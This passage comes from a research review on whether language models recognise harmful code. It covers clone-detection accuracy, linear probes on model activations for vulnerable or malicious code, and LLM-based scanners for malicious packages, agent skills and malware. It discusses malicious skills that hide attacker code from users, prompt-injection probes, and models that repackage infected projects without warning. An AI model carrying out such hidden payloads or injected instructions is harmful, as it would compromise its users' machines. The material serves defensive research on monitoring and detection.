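| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 55.3% | 67.3% | 56.7% | 59.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 1.2% |

Sun and colleagues expected clones to be harder to detect between programs in different languages than between programs in the same language, but o4-mini did slightly better across languages. It seems able to recognize the same function despite differences in syntax, at least in short contest programs that may have been in its training data.

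Mistral 7B called almost every pair equivalent. In the study by Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues, a Mistral model of the same size reached an F1 of 0.934 and a precision of 0.929. The prompts differed, but so did the pairs the model had to reject. Recognizing that two programs address different problems is much easier than noticing that one of two similar programs does something wrong. The harder task is closer to recognizing an infected project, where a few planted lines change the behavior of otherwise ordinary code.

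Even o4-mini became much less reliable on difficult problems. It accepted 83.0% of equivalent pairs on the easiest problems but 54.2% on the hardest, while the share of non-equivalent pairs it accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. Surface similarity also made it somewhat more likely to accept a pair, after controlling for difficulty and length, but actual equivalence had a far larger effect. This suggests that strong models do not judge code only by its appearance.

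Sun and colleagues examined 81 pairs that o4-mini repeatedly got wrong. Asking it to reason step by step corrected 9. Of the other 72, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 36 and Gemini 3 Flash solved 31, while all three models failed on 24. In 17 of the 72, o4-mini's answer was correct or defensible, often because the problem allowed several valid outputs. The most common real errors concerned details of execution, such as overlooking that one program divided out each factor it found while the other did not. The study chose these pairs because o4-mini had failed on them, so the results don't measure the newer models' overall accuracy.

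Smaller models can fail clone detection tests by not giving a usable answer. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Khajezade, Fard and Shehata, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave a usable answer for only 24.3% of Rust and Ruby pairs. Training it on explanations written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, raised this to 67.7%. Studies that count unusable answers as wrong therefore don't separate poor comprehension from poor formatting.

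### Asking the same question again

A model that understands two programs should give the same answer every time it is asked about them. Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues asked each question five times. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer all five times for more than 90% of pairs in nearly every test, and o3-mini did so with all four prompts. Llama 3.1 changed its answer at least once for at least 40% of pairs, and for 80% with one prompt.

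Llama's F1 still varied by at most about 0.03, presumably because changes in one direction offset changes in the other. A stable score can therefore hide unstable judgments about individual programs. On the harder pairs in Sun and colleagues' study, o4-mini gave inconsistent answers for 162 of 900 pairs (18%) across three runs.

Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues did not test whether swapping the order of the two programs changes the answer. This would be useful because order doesn't affect whether two programs do the same thing, so swapping them would show whether an irrelevant change in presentation affects the judgment. Repeating an identical question measures randomness but not the effect of presentation.

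### When true clones are rare

Most clone datasets contain far more clones than a search through real software would. Suppose a project has 1,000 functions. This makes 499,500 possible pairs, of which perhaps 500 are clones. A detector finds 95% of the clones and wrongly flags 2% of the other pairs:

| | Balanced test | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Clone pairs | 500 | 500 |
| Other pairs | 500 | 499,000 |
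| Clones found | 475 | 475 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9,980 |
| Precision | 97.9% | 4.5% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the project a developer would have to check about 22 reports to find one clone.

In *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection*, Heinze (2026) trained five detectors on BigCloneBench and tested them on four other datasets, where F1 fell by about 41% on average. One dataset, from large open-source projects, had 66 clone pairs and 546 non-clone pairs. CodeBERT's recall on it was 0.94 but its precision was only 0.15, so it found about 62 clones and raised roughly 350 false alarms. NIL, a conventional tool that compares sequences of code symbols, found only 53% of the clones but raised no false alarms.

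### Matching function and judging harm

Once someone has found a problem in a piece of code, clone detection can help find the same problem elsewhere. Kitsios and colleagues report that Microsoft developers found a snippet that could corrupt a program's memory, searched for clones of it and discovered three more snippets with similar flaws. A similar search could find copies of known malicious code, and a detector that recognized Type 4 clones could also find rewritten versions.

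But matching two pieces of code doesn't establish whether the original is harmful. Two identical copies of the script that encrypts a home directory are clones regardless of who runs them or why.

None of these studies asked models whether the programs were safe. Researchers could test directly whether safety judgments are consistent by showing a model a program and its faithful translation in separate conversations, asking whether each is safe, and then asking whether the two do the same thing. If the model gave different safety verdicts but recognized that the programs were equivalent, a failure to recognize equivalence would probably not explain the difference.

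## Probes for what code does and whether it is safe

A model may compute information that never appears in its refusals, summaries or clone verdicts. Researchers look for such information by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's internal activations. In principle, probes could help show whether a model that repackaged an infected project without comment had detected the planted code. So far, researchers working on code have mostly used probes to study program structure, correctness and accidental vulnerabilities.

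### How a linear probe works

Building a probe for vulnerable code takes four steps:

1. Collect functions with known labels. A common source is security fixes in open-source projects, because each fix supplies a vulnerable version of a function and a fixed one.
2. Run each function through the language model and save the activations from one layer. A layer typically produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Researchers usually keep the list for the last token or average the lists for all tokens.
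3. Fit the classifier. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until vulnerable functions tend to score high and fixed ones low, while the language model itself stays the same.
4. Test the classifier on functions it has not seen. Both versions of a function should be on the same side of the split between training and test data, because they are nearly identical.

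If *h₁* to *hₙ* are the activations, *w₁* to *wₙ* the weights and *b* a constant, the score is:

*score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b*

Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and 0.4, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 0.2. The score would be 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the probe classifies functions with positive scores as vulnerable, it would flag this one.

Researchers keep probes simple so that success depends more on information in the activations than on the probe's own computation. An early example, *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022), recovered the full grammatical structure of code snippets from the activations of five models. But grammatical structure doesn't determine what code does, since a program that deletes files can have the same structure as one that copies them.

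### Measuring a probe with AUROC

A score becomes a verdict only when someone chooses a threshold, and accuracy depends on that choice. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows the share of vulnerable functions that the probe catches against the share of secure functions that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one:

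*AUROC = (comparisons in which the vulnerable function scores higher + half of the ties) ÷ all comparisons*

An AUROC of 1 means that every vulnerable function scores above every secure one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC does not depend on how common vulnerable code is, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when flaws are rare, as clone detectors do in large projects.

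### Shortcuts and controls

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, which may not be the property the researcher is interested in. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed this in *False Sense of Security* with probes that detect harmful requests in ordinary prose. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections.

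To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful subject of each prompt with a harmless one and kept the grammar. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. When the researchers reworded some of the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, which means that much of the signal came from the phrasing. Individual words also affected the probes, which classified 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words as harmful.

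One safeguard is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only surface features. In Wang and colleagues' study, a classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar collections. Another safeguard is to remove the effect of a suspected shortcut. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used activations from the end of a programming prompt to predict whether a small Qwen model would solve the task, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, perhaps because longer tasks tend to be harder. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842, so length explains only a little of the result.

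A second danger is that the probe learns to do the task itself. Activations might record only the words in a program, and a powerful probe could learn to work out from those words what the program does. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to check for this. Researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that succeeds can learn arbitrary labels by itself, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence that the activations encode what the program does.

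Neither kind of control shows whether the model uses the information. To test this, researchers can change the activations and check whether the output changes. The experiment on harmfulness and refusal directions described earlier did this for requests in prose.

### Emergent program semantics

Before probes provided strong evidence, some researchers suspected that code models represent more than the surface of a program. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, hid a comparison symbol in a program and swapped the two branches of the condition, so a model had to supply the opposite symbol to preserve the program's behavior. Small code models usually did so. Their activations were also closer together for equivalent programs than for programs that only looked alike.

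Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used probes to test the idea in a much simpler setting. They trained a model from scratch on programs that control a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. The programming language has five operations (move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up) and no loops or conditions.

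The training text contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations. Each program followed five starting grids and the five grids that it produced from them. The model learned only to predict the next token, and the text included no grids from partway through a program. By the end of training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard recorded its activations and ran the operations written so far to see where the robot would be. They trained probes on these activations to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether an obstacle was ahead. The linear probe's combined accuracy was 63.2%, and a larger nonlinear probe reached 82.3%. In the second half of training, probe accuracy rose with the model's ability to write correct programs.

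These results could still mean that the activations held only a list of operations and that the probes had learned to work out the robot's positions from it. A control task with random labels could not rule this out, because random labels would destroy the orderly relationship between operations and positions. A probe would fail on them even if it could interpret a list of operations perfectly.

Jin and Rinard's solution was to give the operations new meanings. In one version, "turn left" meant turn right and the reverse. In the other, every operation got a new meaning. They ran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the new positions from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of operations, learning the new meanings should have been about as easy as learning the original ones. These are the accuracies for the robot's current state:

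| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Network with two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, which suggests that the model's activations already represented something about the robot's real path. Thimmaiah and colleagues also swapped the meanings of symbols, but they gave the new rules to the model. Here the model's activations stayed the same, and only the probe's task changed.

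The size of the effect is less certain. Under the original rules, the two marker operations leave the robot's direction and position unchanged. When all meanings changed, these operations became turns, which may have made the robot's path harder for any probe to predict. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but the resulting drop was only 1.7 points for the most powerful probe. The model had also seen the real final grids, which could help a probe predict the original path but not the altered one.

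The experiment still shows that training on text alone can give a model some internal representation of what a program does. It does not show how well a commercial model tracks a long program with loops, files and network connections. The model in the experiment was also writing the program, whereas a model asked to transform code has to read a program it is given.

### Vulnerable functions and their fixed versions

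Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) used probes on real software in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*. They studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters and three collections of C code that pair vulnerable samples with secure versions. The main collection has 1,618 pairs. They used the same kind of activations to try to predict what type of flaw the code had and whether it had a flaw at all.

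Probes tested on two flaw types at a time, using only the vulnerable samples, had a median AUROC of 0.877, so they could usually tell one type from the other. The best AUROC for separating vulnerable code from fixed code was 0.648, and a small nonlinear probe did no better.

The result for flaw types is limited evidence of security knowledge, because a probe could separate code that builds a database query from code that copies memory by their function calls, without detecting a flaw in either. Similar types of memory flaw were much harder to tell apart, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.72. A probe cannot use the subject of a function to tell a vulnerable version from a fixed one, because the two share most of their code.

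Melo and colleagues then compared the two versions of each function directly. They averaged the activations of the vulnerable samples, subtracted the average for the fixed ones and scaled the result to a length of 1:

*d = (v̄ − s̄) ÷ ‖v̄ − s̄‖*

Here *v̄* is the average for vulnerable code, *s̄* is the average for secure code, and the double bars stand for length. The result, *d*, is a direction in the space of activations. For a new pair with activations *vᵢ* and *sᵢ*, the ordering is correct if the vulnerable version lies further along this direction:

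*(vᵢ − sᵢ) · d > 0*

The dot product multiplies matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results, as a linear probe does. The direction ordered 87% to 88% of pairs correctly across most layers, compared with 50% for guessing. Averages for groups of models were slightly lower, between 83% and 86%.

An example shows how pairs can be easy to order when single functions are hard to classify. Suppose three functions get these scores:

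| | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Function A | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Function B | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Function C | 8.1 | 8.0 |

The vulnerable version scores higher than the fixed one in all three pairs. But AUROC compares every vulnerable version with every fixed one. The vulnerable version of A scores higher than one fixed version, that of B scores higher than two, and that of C scores higher than all three. The vulnerable version therefore scores higher in 6 of 9 comparisons, so the AUROC is about 0.67.

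A single threshold does no better. If the probe flags everything above 5.05, it classifies both versions of B correctly, but it clears both versions of A and flags both versions of C, so it gets 4 of 6 right. No other threshold gets more than 4, because the flaw adds only 0.1 to each score, while the differences between functions are far larger.

Melo and colleagues note that code under inspection usually comes without a secure version for comparison. The same limit presumably applies to transformation requests, since a model asked to translate one file has no secure version of it. A signal that can only tell which of two versions is safer might therefore not help the model decide whether the file is safe. Melo and colleagues suggest using the signal in code review, where the code is available both before and after a proposed change.

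Even the ordering may partly reflect code changes in general rather than security, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, because the vulnerable version in these pairs always comes before an edit and the secure version after it. They also found that a direction learned from one family of flaws ordered pairs from other families correctly 83.9% of the time on average. That result could come from a general signal for vulnerability or from a signal for code that someone later edited. Pairs from ordinary refactoring could separate these explanations, but the researchers knew of little suitable data for C.

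### The internal signal and the written verdict

In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) compared activation probes with the models' own answers. Wiryadi trained the probes on Python functions with four types of flaw, then tested them on real vulnerabilities of other types, including 147 that developers had fixed by changing a single function.

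For the comparison, Wiryadi asked each model whether a function was vulnerable and measured how much probability it gave to "yes" as opposed to "no". A pair counted as correct if this probability was higher for the vulnerable version. The prompts contained no examples, contained a few, or asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model works through the problem before answering. The table shows the share of pairs in the right order:

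| Model | No examples | A few examples | Chain-of-thought | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.8% | 44.5% | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.0% | 56.5% | 55.5% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 33.6% | 35.4% | 44.7% | 60.8% |
| Devstral-Small | 48.6% | 45.6% | 53.1% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3% | 49.3% | 56.2% | 63.4% |

The probe scored highest for every model, but its lead over chain-of-thought prompting was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. Prompting was a weak baseline for that model, since it ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly with any prompt. The probe's lead over the simpler prompts is clearer.

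The written verdicts were much less useful than the probabilities. The models gave both versions the same verdict in 72% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt. They called the vulnerable version vulnerable and the fixed version safe in only 1% to 13% of pairs.

Wiryadi's probes could also classify single functions, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85 on flaw types included in their training data. Linear probes can therefore sometimes classify code without a comparison version better than Melo and colleagues' results suggest. However, Wiryadi's probes did no better than chance in preliminary tests on flaw types found mainly in C and C++, whereas Melo and colleagues ordered most of their C pairs correctly. Wiryadi leaves open whether the language, the amount of data or the flaw types caused the failure.

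Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, collected written verdicts on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions from 68 models. Their results show that the problem with verdicts is not limited to small or old models:

| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
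| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% |

For 37 of the 68 models, the share of pairs with both verdicts right did not clearly exceed the share with both wrong. Giving both functions in a pair the same verdict does not always indicate poor judgment. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite earlier work showing that many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, which can't be determined from the function alone. A fixed function may also contain another flaw. Nobody measured how well human experts do on these pairs.

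Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained linear probes on 67 models to distinguish vulnerable functions from their fixed versions. At the best layer, the probes identified the vulnerable function in 76% to 83% of pairs. Always choosing the shorter function would have been correct for 91%, because security fixes usually add code. On pairs of nearly equal length, the probes' median accuracy was 78%, compared with 64% for a baseline that counted words and symbols, so there the probes had picked up something beyond length and word counts. But on the 125 pairs where the fix removed code, their median accuracy was only 55%.

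The signal therefore depends heavily on code that fixes add. It could reflect real security information, since a missing check is a common flaw that adding the check repairs. It could also be an artifact of the data set, in which added checks mark the fixed version whether or not they make the function safer. Melo and colleagues also controlled for length, but their detailed figures are for classifying single functions and don't rule out a similar problem in ordering pairs.

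A more practical test is to score functions one at a time. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) did this on 435 pairs of C and C++ functions, using three recent open models. It used a nonlinear probe that could give some tokens more weight than others, and the prompt included information about the surrounding project. The probe's accuracy was 58.9% to 60.0%, which was 7.4 to 8.7 points higher than that of the same models' direct verdicts on the same prompts.

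The probe did better than the verdicts, but 60% is not far above guessing. With the best single model, GLM-5.3-Flash, it labeled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and reversed the labels in 2.3%. In the other three quarters, it gave both versions the same label. A probe that has to use a threshold has much the same difficulty as a written verdict.

These results don't establish that the models recognize the flaws and fail to report them. The comparison favors the probe because it learns from labeled examples, which a model answering a question usually doesn't. Lbath and Amini trained their probe on 3,789 pairs. Such training can teach a probe what the data set counts as vulnerable, including patterns that would be useless on other data. Information can also be present in the activations without affecting what the model writes. Cichoń and Dmitruk point out that they didn't test whether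 changing the activations would change the model's verdict.

In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) derived corrections from the differences between vulnerable and secure samples. When a probe detected a risk while a model was writing code, they added the matching correction to the model's activations. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this increased the share of secure code by 8.9% and slightly improved its score on a general coding test. Changing activations can therefore make generated code more secure, but the experiment doesn't show that models normally rely on the same signal to judge code that a user supplies.

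### Typing errors and code not yet written

Before a model writes code, its activations may also hold some information about how secure that code will be. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, randomly replaced one character, three characters or a whole token in programming prompts, then tested the resulting code for function and security. They used three open code models and five programming languages.

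Changing a single character in the prompt could lead a model to write vulnerable code instead of secure code. In one case, a stray letter after the word "otherwise" led DeepSeek-Coder to omit a check that kept extracted files inside the intended folder. The prompt still asked for the same program, and a human reader would barely notice the difference. Other changes made vulnerable code secure.

The researchers then trained probes on the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model wrote anything. The probes predicted whether the code would be both functional and secure, with an average AUROC of around 0.70. The average was higher for flaws in handling input, such as a missing check on data from a user (0.753), than for insecure settings, such as a weak encryption method (0.674).

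Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model determines the overall structure of a function early, including whether it will contain a check, and chooses individual settings only when it reaches them. This is plausible, but they sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand, seemingly after seeing which ones were easier to predict. The statistical test may therefore overstate the certainty of the difference between the groups. Each probe also covered variants of only one programming task, so none was tested on recognizing security problems in a new task.

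Correctness probes can be hard to transfer from one setting to another. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) found a direction that separated correct programs from incorrect ones better than the models' stated confidence did. In the follow-up *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) varied how they extracted the direction and found no single best method.

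They also tried to get a cleaner signal from pairs of programs that differed only in one deliberate bug, but this did not improve the direction. On one benchmark, a direction learned from such pairs separated the buggy versions from the correct ones very well but did not help choose the correct program from a set of ordinary attempts. Carefully matching the data can remove shortcuts and still produce a probe that is too narrow to be useful.

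### From accidental flaws to malicious code

The security probes for code described here all target accidental flaws. A limited search found no published probe for malicious behavior in code that a user supplies. The closest work is on text. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests probes for malicious intent on 13 collections of chat prompts, jailbreaks and injected instructions. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes for agents that read emails, web pages and files written by other people. This resembles working on a project that contains malicious code, but the probes target instructions aimed at the agent, not code that does harm when it runs.

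Results for vulnerable code may not carry over to malicious code. Fixing a vulnerability usually means adding code, so a probe trained on fixes may learn to associate safety with added checks, or with added code in general. Infecting a project also means adding code, so a probe that learned the broader association could score the infected version as safer than the original. This is an inference from how the data sets are built, and no study described here tested it.

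A direct test of whether models recognize malicious code would need malicious and harmless programs with similar names, length and subject matter. Researchers would have to record the model's activations during an ordinary transformation request that doesn't mention safety. If a probe could separate the two groups, researchers could then strengthen the signal and see whether the model warned the user or stopped. Without such a test, the evidence comes mainly from what models do with malicious code and what they say when asked about it.

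## Malware detection when the model is asked directly

Anyone can ask a model whether a file is malicious, while reading its activations takes special access. When asked directly, the model also does not have to check for harm unprompted. If it identifies a file as malicious when asked but translates the same file without comment, the lack of a warning cannot be due to an inability to recognize the harm.

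### Plain models and open-source packages

Attackers publish malicious packages on PyPI and npm, the main public collections of Python and JavaScript software, and wait for developers to install them. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the source code of Python files and asked whether each file was malicious. The models had no tools. The verdicts cover only 103 files, 10 of them malicious, although the abstract mentions 4,070 packages.

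The models usually caught the malicious files but often flagged harmless ones too. Recall fell below 50% in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and settings, while precision fell below 50% in 51%. GPT-4.1 had a nearly perfect average F1 of 0.99, and three open models each had a perfect score in at least one combination. With only ten malicious files, however, a perfect score is weak evidence. A model that generally catches 75% of malicious files would catch all ten about 6% of the time.

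Results depended heavily on the prompt. Average F1 was 0.74 with a plain question and 0.23 when the prompt included a few examples, compared with about 0.18 for flagging every file. Gemma 4 31B scored 1.00 with the plain question and 0.15 with a prompt that told it to explore several lines of reasoning. The *MOLOT System Card* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models given examples reached 97% accuracy on PyPI files, so examples don't always hurt performance.

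Models may also have seen some public packages in training. To check for this, *MalTotal* (2026) tested its detection system, which is built around a language model, on 260 malicious packages released after GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The system still performed well, only slightly worse than on older packages.

A model can reach a correct verdict without understanding the attack. Ryan and colleagues also gave the models 370 malicious packages and asked which of 47 signs of malice each contained. On average, the models found 41% of the signs. Many of those they missed depended on information outside the code, such as whether a package's name imitates a more popular one. Many of the signs they wrongly reported were ordinary operations, such as a network request or a standard installation step.

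Ryan and colleagues conclude that the models scan for keywords and do not follow the program's logic. The errors fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by changing keywords. One package is a small counterexample, because the human label referred to an attack that was commented out and could not run, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 identified a command that would run.

Expert knowledge may help more than extra reasoning. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compared a system that gives its model experts' explanations of why code is malicious with one that has its model critique its own answer over three rounds. Recall was 49 points higher for the first system, though the two may differ in other ways. The paper uses the term "capability-intent gap" for the difference between behavior and intent.

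### What the model adds to a scanner

Coding agents can load skills, which are folders of instructions, and often scripts, for particular tasks. In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that screens skills before an agent installs them. It searches the text for 530 suspicious patterns and accepts the skill if it finds none. Otherwise, it sends the passages around the matches to GPT-5.4 mini for a verdict.

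The researchers tested SkillGate on 1,500 real, harmless skills and 150 malicious ones written by hand. They also tested the patterns and the model separately. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless files that a detector flags:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 90.0% | 25.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini alone, whole files | 80.4% | 82.2% | 1.76% |
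| SkillGate | 76.9% | 87.5% | 1.13% |

Most of SkillGate's ability to tell malicious skills from harmless ones comes from the model, which does about as well without the patterns. The patterns mainly help by cutting the text sent to the model by 77%. The small difference in false alarms could be chance, since three runs of SkillGate on the same files produced 7, 24 and 20.

The software around a model can also make the model seem less capable than it is. Yang and colleagues tested a Cisco scanner that sends every file to the same GPT-5.4 mini, and it found only 18.0% of the malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested Cisco's scanner with the same model on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, and it found 92.7% of the malicious ones. The two tests used different skills, and Yang and colleagues counted only the most severe warnings. The false-alarm rate was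 also much higher in *MalSkillBench*, at 36.6% compared with 0.73%.

MalSkillBench includes two scanners that can run with or without a language model:

| Scanner | Recall without model | Recall with model | False alarms without model | False alarms with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 35.6% | 92.7% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| Sentry | 28.7% | 98.4% | 13.7% | 23.4% |

Adding a model greatly increased recall for both scanners, but they also flagged more harmless skills. Guo, Jia and colleagues explain that harmless skills often install other software, run system commands or ask for access tokens, just as malicious ones do.

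Some results go against the idea that models judge mainly by wording. Cisco's scanner with the model found 96.5% of the skills with harmful code but only 83.1% of those with harmful prose instructions to the agent. For AI-Infra-Guard, another scanner that uses a model, the figures were 99.2% and 74.8%. This is only indirect evidence, because Cisco's scanner also has fixed rules for code, and harmful instructions can use harmless-sounding language.

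As with code clones, precision falls when malicious skills are rare. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries. They ran the 4,287 that matched suspicious patterns and confirmed that 157 were malicious. At the rates in the first table, SkillGate would find about 121 of the 157 and raise about 1,110 false alarms, so about one warning in ten would be correct. The true number of malicious skills may be higher, because they did not run the skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

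### Judging recorded behavior

A model reading source code has to work out what the program would do before it can judge whether that is harmful. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) largely removed the first step by giving Gemini 3 Pro reports of what Windows programs had done in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious software. The reports list events such as new processes, deleted files and changed settings. The researchers removed any verdicts that other tools had added.

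Gemini classified 500 reports from malicious programs and 500 from harmless ones. It identified 96.2% of the malicious programs and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones. Three of the 19 malicious programs it missed had no verdict because the request returned a prohibited-content error. Gemini evidently associates many kinds of recorded behavior with malware, but it can give too much weight to behavior that harmless programs also show. It flagged one harmless program partly for changing the computer's proxy settings, which 2.3% of the harmless programs in a larger sample also did.

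To reduce such errors, Saul and colleagues had Gemini turn suspicious behaviors into detection rules and discarded any rule that matched a harmless program in the training data. Their full system, Trident, takes a majority vote among these rules, Gemini's own verdict and a decision tree, a conventional classifier that uses features of the file itself, such as the functions it imports.

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate |
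|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 96.2% | 8.8% |
| Gemini's rules alone | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Decision tree alone | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Gemini alone found about as many malicious programs as the full system, so the other parts mainly removed false alarms. The comparison is approximate because Gemini alone was tested on only 1,000 reports, while the other results cover a year of test data.

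All these programs date from 2020 or earlier, so Gemini could have learned about them in training. The researchers therefore generated new rules from malware first seen in 2026 and tested them on 589 other samples from that year. Recall was 93.9%, almost the same as before. Memorization therefore probably does not explain the rules' success, but the researchers did not repeat the test for Gemini's direct verdicts.

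The approach also depends on the program showing malicious behavior while it runs in the sandbox. Most of the malware that the rules missed had very short reports, often because it crashed or detected the sandbox.

### Decompiled programs and analysis tools

*Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used decompiled Android apps. Decompiling turns a finished program back into something like source code. The original comments are lost, so they cannot affect the verdict, but many names can survive.

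In Malaika, program-analysis tools first pick out functions that use sensitive features of the phone or contain suspicious text. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then examines each function. It can request summaries of related code and search MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques. A second instance of the model checks whether the evidence supports each finding, and another combines the accepted findings into a report.

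The test set had 230 malicious and 25 harmless apps. Qian and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and also tested MalEval, a simpler method that uses a single pass through a model. The last column of the table covers only 20 apps and gives the share of reported attack techniques that matched a reference list:

| System | Malicious apps identified | Harmless apps cleared | Techniques matching the list |
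|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika | 93.1% | 96.0% | 67.6% |
| One agent doing all the roles | 92.7% | 96.0% | 66.8% |
| No program-analysis tools | 98.3% | 92.0% | 27.9% |
| No ATT&CK search | 91.3% | 88.0% | 31.7% |
| No reviewer | 92.3% | 92.0% | 65.0% |
| MalEval | 90.6% | 91.3% | 32.6% |

Qian and colleagues don't clearly define the measure in the third column, but its values fit a set of about 25 harmless apps. If so, each app accounts for about 4 points, and the differences in that column are small. The tools therefore had little effect on the verdicts, and Malaika identified slightly more of the malicious apps without program analysis. But the tools greatly affected whether the system could correctly describe the attack.

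When the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code used the same DeepSeek model, only 19.7% and 15.7% of the techniques they reported were on the list. Qian and colleagues take this as evidence that the surrounding system matters as well as the model. With GPT-5.4, 56.2% of the reported techniques matched in Codex and only 42.1% in Malaika. This complicates the claim, because a system that helps one model can evidently be a poor fit for another.

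Claude Code with Opus 4.7 found about half of the listed techniques, twice as many as Malaika, and 59.0% of the techniques it reported were on the lists. The lists cover only what is known about each malware family, so some of the unlisted techniques it reported were probably real.

Microsoft's Project Ire (SiliconANGLE, 2025) also analyzes compiled programs. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the system receives a Windows file with no information about the file's origin or purpose. Its language models call decompilers, sandboxes and other tools, summarize important functions and record evidence for each conclusion. A separate tool checks those conclusions against the evidence and statements from human experts.

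Microsoft's Project Ire did well on a public set of Windows drivers, the programs that let the system control hardware, with 98% precision, 83% recall and a 2% false alarm rate. In a second test, on nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify, precision was still 89% and the false alarm rate 4%, but recall fell to 26%. These files were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized them.

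Microsoft gives no result for the language models without the tools, so it is unknown how much each contributed. In the second test, even a system designed to look for malicious behavior, with extensive tools, missed about three quarters of the hardest cases. A model that transforms files like these without comment may be unable to recognize them as malware.

### Names, comments and documentation

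None of these evaluations changed names or comments while keeping the malicious behavior the same, so they cannot show how much names and comments affect a model's verdict. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen warn that attackers could use harmless-sounding names to mislead models, but their tests included no malware.

The closest direct evidence is *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a small case study of Claude Opus 4.6. False comments and alarming names on harmless calculations did not change how the model read the code, while malicious operations could make it refuse. This suggests that a strong model can judge the operations themselves, but the study is too small to show how often it does so.

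Most of SkillGate's false alarms involved encoded text in documentation or code examples. The model flagged this text as suspicious when the context did not clearly show that it was harmless.

However, taking documentation into account is often sensible. Guo, Jia and colleagues argue that the key question for a skill is usually whether its advertised task justifies what it does. Liu and colleagues describe a real skill that was advertised as a calculator but contained code that gave an attacker control of the user's computer. The same code could be legitimate in a remote administration tool, so a detector needs the description to tell the two apart.

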